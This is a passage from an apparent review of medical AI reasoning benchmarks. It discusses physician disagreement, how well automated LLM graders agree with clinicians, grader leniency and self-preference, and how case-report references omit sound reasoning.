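|---|---|
| One physician with another | 68% |
| The model with the majority of three physicians | 74% |
| A physician with a majority that includes that physician's vote | 84% |

All of them are equally good, but the model appears to beat the physicians by six points in one comparison and trail them by ten in another.

This makes ER-Reason's results more convincing in one respect. Without help, the models' final rankings had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.63 with the physicians' consensus, below the 0.766 between the two physicians. The comparison should have favoured the models, so the shortfall is probably real. Seven of the eight models exceeded 0.766 with help, when they were given all the physicians' own rationales.

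Med Evidence Bench has a fairer design. It compares each physician with the other two, and a fourth decides where those two disagree. The reference is therefore a majority of three that excludes the physician being tested. Zhao and colleagues also compared their automated grader with a majority of three, so the two sets of figures are almost directly comparable.

The cardiovascular study also scored clinicians and models against the same answer key. The clinicians' pooled kappa was 0.52, and five of the eleven models matched or exceeded it. But raters with equal kappas can make different mistakes. Several model outputs misplaced a patient by two risk classes, which no clinician did.

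### Disagreement limits which models a benchmark can separate

Random marking errors shrink the measured difference between two models, because each model gains some points it didn't earn and loses some that it did. If the errors are equally common for both models and for both kinds of mark, the size of the effect depends only on A, the share of judgements on which two raters agree:

measured gap = real gap × √(2A − 1)

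| Agreement between two raters | A real gap of 10 points appears as | Criteria needed, compared with perfect marking |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 points | about 1.1 times as many |
| 75% | 7.1 points | about twice as many |
| 55% | 3.2 points | about ten times as many |

The last two rows are the ends of the range for HealthBench's physicians. A large benchmark can compensate for this kind of error in a way that a study with nine cases can't. Yano and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 7.57 and o3 second with 7.39. With an intraclass correlation of 0.36, four other specialists could easily change that order. The significant differences they mark in their chart are between Llama 4 Maverick, which came last, and other models.

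In Brodeur and colleagues' emergency results, o1's lead over two physicians was fairly solid at triage but very fragile by admission. At triage, o1 listed the exact or a very close diagnosis for 51 of 76 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the physicians. By admission, it led the better physician by 62 to 60. A list had to score at least 4 to count, so the result depends on how the markers settled disagreements between 3 and 4, and two different decisions could have erased the lead at admission.

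If each physician marks a different model, one who is stricter than the others will make that model look worse, and adding more cases will not fix this. Having every rater mark every model, as the kidney specialists did, prevents the problem. Raters can still prefer different models. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians compared notes written by language models, and pairs of physicians chose the same model as better only 62% to 74% of the time.

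### Is disagreement noise or information?

If disagreement is noise, the remedy is better instructions, more raters and adjudication. The oncology experiment supports this view, because marking rules raised agreement between the two experts from 55% to 92%. The rules would not have done so if the experts had disagreed because they held different beliefs about cancer drugs.

The opposing view is that competent doctors differ because medicine often allows more than one good answer. In the gallbladder study, specialists agreed well on the clear cases and poorly on the others, which fits this view. In heart surgery, agreement stayed close to chance even after the evaluators had seen suggested answers, and according to the paper, several strategies may be acceptable. Neither result is conclusive, because hard cases also produce more mistakes, and a poorly designed marking scale could produce a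 kappa of 0.08 even if each case had only one good answer.

Whether to treat disagreement between physicians as noise seems to depend on the task. Doing so is reasonable when they disagree about whether a response contains a particular step, because the criterion is often vague. But when they disagree about what belongs in the reference, a single adjudicated list can penalise a model for an answer that one good doctor would support and another would not. Script concordance tests avoid this by giving partial credit for minority answers. Similarly, a benchmark of written steps could give less weight to a step that only one of two physicians included, or it could at least publish both original lists with the final one.

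Keeping every disagreement also means keeping careless errors along with considered opinions. A short reason from each annotator would help separate the two. An annotator who writes "I overlooked the troponin result" has made an error, but one who writes "nobody would have suspected a heart attack here" is giving an opinion that another competent doctor might share.

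## Can an automated grader stand in for clinicians?

Marking by clinicians is slow as well as inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues report that medical experts needed about 62 hours to mark one model's explanations for MedThink-Bench, while GPT-4o-mini did the same work in 52 minutes for about 80 cents. Neither time includes the hours experts had already spent writing the reference steps. These savings explain why nearly every large benchmark uses an automated grader, but the grader is useful only if its marks are close to those clinicians would give.

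### What the reference adds

Zhou and colleagues had experts mark the explanations of twelve models, then scored the same explanations in three other ways.

| Method | Correlation with the experts' scores, lowest to highest model | Agreement with the experts' ranking (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini without them | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
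| Five measures of text similarity | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.88 means that the grader and the experts agreed on the order of about 62 pairs and disagreed on 4. Without the expert steps, the grader agreed with the experts on about 35 pairs and disagreed on 31, which is little better than chance.

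Without a reference, GPT-4o-mini had to estimate how many steps a question required and then count how many of them the explanation supported. Its scores were far too high. It gave every model between 0.823 and 0.907, while the experts' scores ran from 0.453 for Med42-70B to 0.759 for MedGemma-27B. With the expert steps, it gave those two models 0.482 and 0.769, very close to the experts' scores.

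This is good evidence that a reference helps a small, fairly old grader. A stronger model has more medical knowledge and might benefit less from it.

### The experts had written the reference

The comparison would be more convincing if the experts who marked the explanations had not helped write the reference. In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues credit ten people with "data annotation and human evaluation", so the same experts did both. The paper doesn't make clear whether anyone marked answers to questions they had annotated themselves.

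It also describes the experts' task in two ways. In one, the experts decided for themselves how many steps a question needed and counted how many of those the model had supplied. In the other, they marked whether the model had supplied each step in the reference. The second fits the results better, because Zhou and colleagues also report the grader's precision and recall against the experts, which can be calculated only if both marked the same steps.

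If so, the high correlations show that GPT-4o-mini can apply the experts' list much as the experts do, which is most of what a benchmark needs from a grader. But clinicians who had never seen the list might have given different scores. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the unaided grader, which had to write its own list while the experts worked from the reference.

On individual steps, the grader's precision averaged 0.849 and its recall 0.839, meaning that the experts had rejected about 15% of the steps it credited and that it missed about 16% of the steps they credited. In one false positive, the grader credited an idea that Qwen3-32B later abandoned. In one false negative, it treated an explanation as lacking key information that the experts found there.

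Precision and recall can make a grader look better than it is when most steps are present. Treating each model's average expert score as the share of steps it supplied gives these estimates:

| | Med42-70B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the experts credited | 45% | 76% |
| Grader's F1 | 0.847 | 0.911 |
| Share of missing steps that the grader credited | 17% | 32% |
| Cohen's kappa, grader and experts | 0.71 | 0.62 |

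The grader had a higher F1 on MedGemma's explanations than on Med42's, but its kappa was lower, and it credited about a third of the steps that MedGemma had left out, nearly twice the rate for Med42. The F1 score is therefore misleading if the purpose is to find gaps in a strong model's reasoning.

### Small graders give inflated scores

The choice of grader can affect scores more than the differences between models do. When Zhou and colleagues had ten graders score Llama 3.3 70B's explanations, the larger graders gave scores between 0.522 and 0.553. Three small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, scored the same explanations between 0.704 and 0.891. The experts' scores for the best and worst of the twelve models differed by only 0.31, so switching to a small grader could raise a mediocre model above the best one.

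Rewording the prompt had much less effect. Five versions with the same meaning produced scores between 0.538 and 0.567. Good agreement with clinicians on a benchmark has therefore been shown only for the grader tested, and anyone who reruns the benchmark with a cheaper grader needs to check the agreement again.

### Confirming a verdict is easier than giving one

The other benchmarks checked their graders in quite different ways.

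| | MedCaseReasoning | MedR-Bench | Med Evidence Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | One physician | Four evaluators | Three physicians |
| Sample | 89 decisions in 33 cases | 100 cases for each of three tasks | 1,296 decisions on 159 laboratory reports |
| Procedure | Verified the grader's decisions | Verified the grader's decisions | Marked the answers blind |
| Result | 94% confirmed | 98%, 99% and 90% correct | 94.5% agreement, kappa 0.861 |

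Someone who checks a visible decision only has to judge whether it is acceptable, without having to work out the right mark as a blind marker does. This matters for borderline steps, such as the one in the Wilson disease case where the fine-tuned model gave only half of the reason for ruling out tacrolimus. A physician who saw the verdict "found" might well accept it, but might equally have accepted "not found".

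Suppose 80 of 100 decisions are clear and 20 could go either way. A physician who reviews the grader's verdicts and accepts any defensible one will confirm all 100. If the physician and the grader mark separately, they will agree on the 80 clear decisions and, by chance, on about 10 of the others, or 90%. Seeing the grader's verdict may also sway the physician on decisions that would otherwise have been clear.

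An automated grader can agree with at least one expert much more often than it agrees with the majority. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of automated graders, cites a study in which one grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

Wu and colleagues had a board-certified physician check o4-mini's decisions about whether a model's reasoning contained each reference step in MedCaseReasoning. The physician confirmed 84 of 89 (94%). All five errors were in two of the 33 cases, so the sample is less informative than 89 independent decisions would be, and the 95% interval runs from 85% to 100%. The sample came from all the models they evaluated, whose reasoning contained about half of the reference steps on average, so a grader that always answered "found" would have been right only about half the time. o4-mini did much better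 than that, though the 94% probably overstates how often the physician would have reached the same verdict without seeing o4-mini's first.

### When nearly every step is correct

MedR-Bench's figures look even better. Qiu and colleagues report that GPT-4o was right 98% of the time when judging whether a step contributed to the reasoning, 99% when judging whether a step was factually correct, and 90% when looking for a reference step in the model's text.

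But most of the models had factuality scores well above 90%. If 95 of 100 steps are correct, a grader that approves every step is 95% accurate. A grader that also catches four of the five false steps is 99% accurate, with a kappa of 0.88. If it missed one more, its accuracy would be 98% and its kappa 0.74. Five false steps are too few to establish whether a grader can detect medical errors, which is the purpose of a factuality check.

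The grader's 90% accuracy at finding reference steps is the lowest of the three figures but arguably the most informative. Completeness was mostly between 70% and 80%, so a grader that always answered "found" would have been right about 75% of the time. If the grader missed steps as often as it wrongly marked them "found", 90% accuracy would give a kappa of about 0.73.

Med Evidence Bench has the best design of these three. Its physicians had not written the criteria, and they marked the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. Zhao and colleagues compared the grader with the physicians' majority vote and found a macro-F1 of 0.930 (95% interval 0.915 to 0.945) and a kappa of 0.861. Individual physicians, each compared with the others, averaged a macro-F1 of 0.904 and a kappa of 0.810.

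The grader's kappa was lowest on evidence application, at 0.697. Its macro-F1 was lower than the average physician's on only one stage, safety-critical errors (0.906 against 0.930). That difference is well within the margin of error, but a real difference would matter because a single safety-critical error removes all of an answer's points.

All 1,296 decisions concerned answers by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the ten models in the ranking. A grader could agree well with physicians on those answers and still score a model with a different style too high, which this validation could not detect. Zhao and colleagues also did not validate the grader on the standard scenarios, which supply nearly half of the available points.

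### An audit of 21 graders

Jiang and colleagues cite *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which audited 21 graders on general tasks, not medical ones. The graders chose the better of two responses. On MT-Bench, a set of general conversations with human verdicts, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points for every grader.

Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it. MT-Bench has three possible verdicts (the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie). The paper describes these as balanced, which puts chance agreement at about one third. Raw agreement of 85% should then give

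kappa = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

The paper gives about 0.48. The gap probably arises because its raw agreement excludes items people marked as ties, while kappa appears to include them. If so, much of the gap would come from the graders' difficulty in recognising ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was about 10 points.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa has to be worked out for each benchmark. It is 8 points for Med Evidence Bench, and it was 21 points in another medical study cited by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Subtracting 33 to 41 points from a medical benchmark's agreement figure would therefore be a mistake.

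In the same audit, Norman and colleagues ran graders several times on the same items and swapped the order of the two responses. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent from run to run, with a reliability of 0.992, but it had the strongest position bias, favouring one position about 69% of the time. Most medical benchmarks have the grader mark one response at a time, which avoids this bias. Even then, a grader can be consistent without being accurate, since one that credits every step will give the same marks each time.

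Graders that did well on one task did not always do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether graders can identify objectively correct answers. The audit ran all the models with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum, and some might do better with more reasoning. Even so, a grader's record on general conversations is poor evidence that it can grade clinical reasoning.

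### Ten physicians and nine graders in Germany

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) provides the fairest comparison between automated graders and individual doctors. Five language models each answered 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards for German medical students. Physicians and nine automated graders then marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained. Both groups had a reference answer, which their instructions described as guidance rather than the marking key.

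All ten physicians independently marked the answers to 200 of the questions. Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, and each automated grader with the majority of all ten.

| Rater | Kappa with the majority | Abstained, easiest questions | Abstained, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.709 (mean) | 2.7% (median) | 13.7% (median) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 0% | 0% |
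| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 5.3% | 7.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash graded about as well as a typical physician. Its task may have been slightly harder, because it marked every answer, while physicians could skip those outside their specialty and the kappas leave out these abstentions. The other automated graders in the study did less well, and the two smallest did worst.

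However, these answers were only a word or a short term, so the graders did not have to follow an argument. Deciding whether "phylloquinone" means the same as "vitamin K" is much easier than deciding whether a paragraph gives a sound reason to reject a diagnosis. The result is better evidence of how automated graders perform on an easy task than of how they would perform on MedCaseReasoning or MedR-Bench.

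Raters were instructed to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. Physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, but seven of the nine automated graders abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers. A language model may have broader factual knowledge than any one specialist, so these low rates are not necessarily a sign of overconfidence. But if a grader never abstains, its abstentions can't help identify which marks a physician should review. The small Gemma model did abstain, but about as often on easy questions as on hard ones, so its abstentions would not have helped much either.

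### Do graders favour their own answers?

Five of the nine graders had also answered the questions. Four of them scored their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points higher than graders from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, scored its own answers 4.4 points lower. Philipp and colleagues also found that graders scored answers from related models higher, by 4.0 to 11.5 points, in five of six comparisons.

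They call this evaluator bias. Differences of this size could easily change a ranking, since the physicians' scores for the best two models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, were only 9.4 points apart.

However, the calculation doesn't separate favouritism from general leniency. A grader that gave every model 10 points more than other graders did would show a "bias" of 10 points towards its own answers. General leniency does little harm if the same grader marks every model, because all the scores rise together, whereas favouritism raises only the grader's own score. To separate the two, one would subtract the extra points the grader gives unrelated models from the extra points it gives itself.

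The MedThink-Bench results allow a rough check for favouritism. Dividing the grader's recall by its precision gives the number of steps it credited for each step the experts credited. The ratios are 1.02 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for o3, which come from the same company as the grader, GPT-4o-mini, so there is no sign of favouritism. A strict list of steps may leave less room for favouritism than the looser German instructions did. But the ratios for other models range from 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.08 for Med42-70B, so the grader was slightly harsh on one model and generous to another for reasons unrelated to who made them.

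### More graders do not solve the problem

There is little evidence that letting several graders vote works better than using a single grader. In the German study, the best combination of five graders had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers chose the combination using the same questions they tested it on. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three graders marked replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the clinicians' consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single grader.

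Taking a vote among graders cancels their errors only when they make different ones. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used four graders to judge whether models expressed appropriate uncertainty. On a sample of 50 items, all four were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. Combining the graders did not bring them closer to the clinicians, because a vote does not remove leniency that all the graders share. The sample is small, and the two clinicians agreed only moderately with each other.

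### What a sound validation needs

These studies suggest several checks for anyone who wants to use an automated grader:

- Clinicians should mark the answers before they see the grader's verdict, and some of them should have had no part in writing the reference.
- The sample should include answers from every model in the ranking, with separate results for each. Otherwise it cannot reveal that the grader is kinder to some models than to others.
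- It should contain enough missing or false steps. Estimating a false-credit rate of about 20% to within 10 points takes around 60 of them. If only 5% of steps are false, as in the MedR-Bench example, a random sample would need about 1,200 steps, so it makes more sense to select or plant errors deliberately.
- Kappa should appear beside raw agreement, with results for each type of criterion. The psychosis study's overall kappa of 0.74 concealed a range from 0.34 to 0.97.
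- Individual clinicians should face the same comparison as the grader, as they did in the German study and Med Evidence Bench.
- The final test should use new answers. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMEval-Med*, describe refining their checklists and prompts in response to expert feedback. This is a sensible way to improve a grader, but agreement on the answers that prompted the changes will look better than agreement on fresh ones.
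- Anyone who changes the grader, even to a newer version of the same model, should repeat the validation.

Such a validation also lets researchers correct the scores. If a grader credits 20% of missing steps, overlooks 10% of present ones, and credits a model with 60% of all steps, the true share is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 57%. The correction works only if the two error rates hold for that model, so clinicians still have to mark a sample of its answers, but the grader can mark the rest.

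## What sound reasoning does a reference leave out?

Even a grader that made no mistakes could only check for steps that someone had written down. In the embolism example, the model gave two sound reasons that the reference lacked, about the patient's low oxygen and her pain on breathing in, and neither raised its recall. How often this happens depends on what doctors leave out when they write about a patient.

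### What doctors don't write down

Under the CARE guidelines, an international checklist for case reports, authors should explain their diagnostic reasoning. In *The quality of reporting in case reports of permanent neonatal diabetes mellitus*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked 105 reports of this rare disease of newborns against the guidelines. Almost all (94.3%) named the diagnostic methods, but only 22.9% fully explained the reasoning, while 40.0% explained part of it and 37.1% explained none. According to *The Current Status of Quality of Reporting in Acupuncture Treatment Case Reports*, 12 of 93 Korean reports (12.9%) included the diagnostic reasoning, along with the other diagnoses considered.

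The samples are narrow. A genetic test often settles the diagnosis in neonatal diabetes, and acupuncture reports are mainly about treatment. MedCaseReasoning's filters would also have removed most reports that explain nothing. The percentages therefore don't measure the gaps in any benchmark, but they suggest that authors find it much easier to say which tests they ran than why they ran them.

References leave out some sound reasoning for lack of space. Ankeny (2019), in *Tracing Data Journeys Through Medical Case Reports*, points out that even the CARE guidelines are meant to balance detail against concise writing. References also leave out reasoning because experienced doctors skip steps. Jaarsma, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015), in *Expertise in clinical pathology*, had 13 pathologists, 12 residents and 13 medical students diagnose seven slides of bowel tissue and explain each diagnosis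 aloud. The researchers counted words such as "because" and "so", which they took as signs of a long chain of reasoning, and compared each group's count with the number expected from how much the group said.

| Group | Reasoning words | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 159 | 97 |
| Residents | 63 | 102 |
| Pathologists | 109 | 132 |

On one account, doctors learn with practice to link a finding directly to a diagnosis, without passing through the ideas in between. The word count is a crude measure, and residents used even fewer of these words than pathologists did, relative to expectation. Other research, cited in *Diagnostic Reasoning across the Medical Education Continuum*, found that residents state more facts and rules than either students or faculty. The two findings conflict over residents, but in both, the most experienced doctors spelled out less than one of the less experienced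 groups. A reference written by a senior specialist may therefore be accurate but leave out intermediate steps.

A reference leaves out some reasoning steps because the doctor didn't notice taking them. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) describes a theory in which the first diagnostic ideas come from fast, largely unconscious pattern recognition. Only the checking that follows is deliberate enough for the doctor to describe.

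Hospital and clinic notes also have gaps. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared the notes from 49 visits with recordings. Of these notes, 45 contained an assessment and a plan, but most left out some part of the visit. The contents of a note also depend on who writes it. An intern interviewed for *Exploring reasoning mechanisms in ward rounds* always noted the consultant's impression but called this "just a personal thing".

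AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a note, may widen the gap because they work only from what people say aloud. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), 14 of 17 family physicians who had used scribes described notes that lacked information nobody had spoken. One physician discussed weight loss and nutrition with a patient who had metastatic cancer, and the note did not mention the cancer. Physicians also found it awkward to list aloud the signs a patient did not have, and they avoided voicing early suspicions that might cause alarm. Clinicians in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, also found that the system captured the reasoning behind their questions poorly.

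A benchmark most needs to include reasoning from absent signs, since an absent sign often rules a disease out. DiReCT's notes are older than the software that now writes clinical notes, but a benchmark built from notes written in 2026 would have to consider whether a person or software wrote them.

### Writing after the answer is known

Whoever writes a case report already knows the outcome. In an experiment on everyday judgements rather than medical cases, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* found that people rated an outcome about 61% likely in hindsight and 50% likely in foresight. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* warns of the same bias in doctors who review a case. Once they know the diagnosis, they overestimate how probable it was at the time.

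Knowing the outcome also affects how doctors judge each other's care. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 participants, mostly emergency physicians, rated the quality of care in four written cases. In three of the four, they rated it lower when the patient did badly.

As a result, reference reasoning is likely to be tidier than the doctors' reasoning at the bedside. Before the CT scan, the doctors treating the woman with the embolism might have worried about a tear in the aorta, which can also cause sudden chest pain and kill quickly. After the scan, the swollen calf looks like the obvious clue, and the aorta may not appear in the discussion. A model that sees the case only up to the information cutoff and writes "an aortic tear needs to be excluded" is reasoning well with what it has, but the remark doesn't improve its recall if the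 reference omits that possibility.

In MedCaseReasoning, the model works from the early findings, while the reference comes from someone who had seen everything. DiReCT's physicians also started from the discharge diagnosis. Medical teachers have met the same problem. *Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* describes a course that withheld each case's outcome from both teachers and students, so that students would see how a doctor thinks before knowing the answer. A benchmark could also collect its references from physicians who don't know the outcome.

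### How the gaps affect scores

Wu and colleagues measure recall rather than precision because case reports may not be exhaustive. A model therefore loses no marks for giving a sound reason that the report leaves out, but recall still does not measure how much sound reasoning the model produced.

Suppose a report gives three subtle reasons and a model finds one, for a recall of 33%. If the report had also included three obvious reasons that the model stated, recall would be four in six, or 67%. Recall can also be too high, when the report omits reasons that the model missed too. Since experts tend to omit what seems obvious and models tend to state it, recall is probably more often too low than too high. Wu and colleagues describe the score as adherence to the reasoning patterns of many clinicians, not to a single gold standard.

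The gap is larger in the MedR-Bench task where models choose which tests to order. Qiu and colleagues could not calculate completeness for this task because case reports rarely explain why the doctors chose a test. They could still score efficiency and factuality, which don't need a reference argument.

Qiu and colleagues also compared each model's list of tests with the tests in the report. When models could ask only once, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall, at 43.6%. Precision ranged from 22.8% for an early reasoning version of Gemini to 41.8% for Baichuan-M1. They interpret the low figures as a sign that models often recommend irrelevant tests.

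Some of those tests may have been sensible. Most doctors would order a heart tracing (an ECG) for a breathless patient with chest pain. If the tracing was normal and the case report left it out, a model that asks for it loses precision. The model also doesn't get the result, because the simulated patient replies that no relevant information is available. Clinicians could review a sample of the tests that the models requested but the reports don't mention, to determine how much of the low precision comes from poor requests.

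Treatment raises a similar problem. In 2025, the best models' plans matched the reference in just under 31% of cases, although most models scored above 95% for the factuality of the reasoning behind their plans. Either the models reasoned from true statements to poor plans, or some of their plans were acceptable alternatives to what the patient's doctors did.

Qiu and colleagues anticipated the second possibility, noting that one disease can have several treatment pathways. They therefore gave their grader web search results as well as the documented plan. This should have led the grader to accept some alternative plans, but it is unclear how many, because the human checks of the reasoning scores did not cover its judgments of plans. If clinicians would accept half of the rejected plans, about 65% of all plans would be acceptable, more than double the reported figure. If they would accept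 one in ten, about 38% would be acceptable.

Some evidence suggests that mismatches with the reference are often harmless. In the *BMJ Best Practice* cases described earlier, primary care physicians fully met the reference only half the time, yet the grader classed just 2% of their plans as major deviations. The cases and grader were different, so this result can't be used to correct MedR-Bench's 31%. But it is a good reason not to conclude from that figure that 69% of the plans were wrong.

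### Which patients get written up

Ankeny describes case reports as a way to record unusual presentations of illness, and some critics think they give clinicians a mistaken idea of what is likely. In MedR-Bench, 491 of the 957 diagnosis cases (51%) and 165 of the 496 treatment cases (33%) involve a rare disease.

Rarity alone affected the scores less than one might expect. The models diagnosed rare diseases about as well as the others. In treatment, DeepSeek-R1 scored 30.5% over all cases and 27.3% on the rare ones, while o3-mini scored 27.0% and 23.2%. However, the common diseases in MedR-Bench also come from published reports, so someone must have found those patients unusual too. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about ordinary patients with ordinary illnesses.

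Testing a model on a second set of difficult cases doesn't show how it reasons about ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues also tested their models on 302 cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital conferences. Given ten attempts at each case, OpenAI's o3 found the diagnosis at least once in 62.3% of the conference cases and 64.5% of the MedCaseReasoning cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 43.7% and 48.0%. Wu and colleagues take the similar scores as evidence that their benchmark is valid. The scores are evidence that the two sets pose similar problems, but the hospital also picks its cases because they are hard. A model that leans towards rare diagnoses could do well on both sets and still order too many tests for a patient with a cold.

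MedCaseReasoning's filters also favour one style of argument, because they select reports that openly discuss several diagnoses. The resulting references tend to list the other diagnoses and eliminate them one by one, as in the Wilson disease case, where all three reasons rule something out. A dermatologist who recognises shingles at a glance reasons differently, as does a doctor who tries a treatment and waits to see whether it works. Reports of these kinds of reasoning would usually fail the filters.

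The filters still make sense, since a report with no stated reasoning can't supply a reference. But with them, high recall means agreement with doctors who argue by ruling out alternatives.

### Two clinicians and one answer

Even clinicians with the same style can write different lists. Suppose two of them separately write reference steps for the woman with the embolism. Each lists six steps, and four appear on both lists. The last column shows the steps in the model's original answer.

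| Reasoning step | Clinician A | Clinician B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent knee surgery raises the risk of a clot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The swollen calf suggests a clot in a leg vein | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The clear X-ray makes pneumonia and a collapsed lung unlikely | Yes | Yes | No |
| The CT scan confirms a pulmonary embolism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The normal troponin counts against a heart attack | Yes | No | No |
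| A D-dimer blood test for clots would not help, since surgery also raises the result | Yes | No | No |
| Low oxygen with a clear X-ray fits a blocked artery | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pain on breathing in fits a clot that irritates the lining of the lung | No | Yes | Yes |

The model also wrote a sixth step, the false claim that a normal temperature rules out pneumonia. Its scores depend heavily on whose list the benchmark uses:

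| Reference | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A's six steps | 3/6, or 50% | 3/6, or 50% |
| Clinician B's six steps | 5/6, or 83% | 5/6, or 83% |
| The four shared steps | 3/4, or 75% | 3/6, or 50% |
| The pooled eight steps | 5/8, or 63% | 5/6, or 83% |

Pooling the lists works well for precision, which now equals factuality because only the false step counts against the model. Recall is harder to interpret because no clinician wrote all eight steps. Each clinician would score only 75% against the pool, so 100% is not a realistic maximum, and the model's 63% is 12 points below the clinicians' own score. Pooling also gives long answers a further advantage.

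Two independent lists can give a rough idea of what both clinicians missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and the same formula applies here:

estimated total = (steps on list A × steps on list B) / shared steps = (6 × 6) / 4 = 9

There may be about one more sound step that neither clinician wrote. The formula assumes that the clinicians worked independently and that every step was equally likely to make a list. Steps that both considered too obvious to mention break the second assumption, so the estimate of nine is probably too low. Still, the calculation needs only two lists, and the two original sets of annotations behind MedThink-Bench would be suitable.

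### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Scoring against several references is the best tested of the proposed remedies, but the testing was done outside medicine. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) gives several reference solutions for science and engineering problems that can be solved correctly in more than one way. The same model answer could score very differently against different solutions, as in the embolism example, and an answer earns a high score if it is close to any one of them. That rule would give the embolism answer 83%. It is fair to a model that follows one valid route, but a case with five references offers more chances of a good match than a case with one, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

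*HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of formal logic, builds a set of "minimal sufficient derivations" for each answer, which are valid routes to the conclusion with every unnecessary step removed. Its 1,379 cases average 192 reasoning paths each. This suggests that two or three references may cover only a small part of the valid reasoning, though many of the paths may differ only slightly.

The method would not transfer easily to medicine. For the woman with the embolism, a minimal derivation would be the CT result alone, since it establishes the diagnosis. Her surgery, her calf and the clear X-ray would all count as unnecessary, although they were the reasons for ordering the scan. Someone has to judge which steps a careful doctor needs, because logic can't determine them.

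In their review of rubrics, Jiang and colleagues propose that experts make this judgement by sorting the items for each case into required, optional and prohibited. The X-ray step might be required and the D-dimer step optional, so a model could omit the D-dimer step without losing marks. A claim that a normal temperature rules out pneumonia might be prohibited. Some benchmarks already do part of this: HealthBench subtracts points for harmful content, and Med Evidence Bench lists safety-critical errors. But Jiang and colleagues describe the three-way scheme as a design recommendation that nobody has yet implemented or validated in this form. Its success would depend on clinicians agreeing about what is required, and they often disagree on such questions.

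Clinicians could instead judge the model's steps directly. Jiang and colleagues propose a rubric for judging whether each inference is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point, without requiring strict logical proof. On its five-point scale, a response scores 3 if it has one or two questionable inferences that don't change the main conclusion, and 4 if the evidence supports every important inference. This approach would credit the model's remark about low oxygen whether or not the reference included it. It would also reduce the effect of hindsight, as long as the judges didn't know the final diagnosis. The rubric is still a proposal, and it can't replace a reference entirely, because a response that gives one excellent step and omits the rest contains no bad inferences.

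Judges need to agree on the necessary steps before they can find omissions. *Design of a study on suboptimal cognitive acts in the diagnostic process* shows how this can work. Seven specialists in internal medicine answered questions about twelve patients admitted with breathlessness, then met to revise a draft until they agreed on the best diagnostic process. Separately, the doctors treating such patients listed possible diagnoses, with probabilities, soon after deciding to admit them. The procedure was designed to study doctors' errors, and its agreed process covers breathlessness in general, not one patient. A benchmark could use both a panel to decide which steps are necessary and a record of what doctors thought before they knew the answer. This would be expensive, but a few dozen cases would be enough to estimate how much the cheaper references leave out.

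Recording the date of each source helps identify reasoning that was sound when written but no longer is. Med Evidence Bench records the version of each guideline, though its builders have not yet revised the benchmark. MedCaseReasoning uses reports from as early as 2005, and Wu and colleagues stored each one's publication date. Most are from after 2020, so outdated reasoning may be uncommon, but comparing recall on old and new reports would be an easy first check.

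## What does a high score show about a model's reasoning?

A high score might lead people to three different conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence. If a model's reasoning contains 90% of the reference steps in a benchmark, a hospital might conclude that the model will diagnose its patients well, and a developer might conclude that it has learned to reason as clinicians do. A doctor who reads one of the model's explanations might assume that it gives the actual reasons for the model's answer. The evidence for this last conclusion is the weakest.

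### Do models that reason better also diagnose better?

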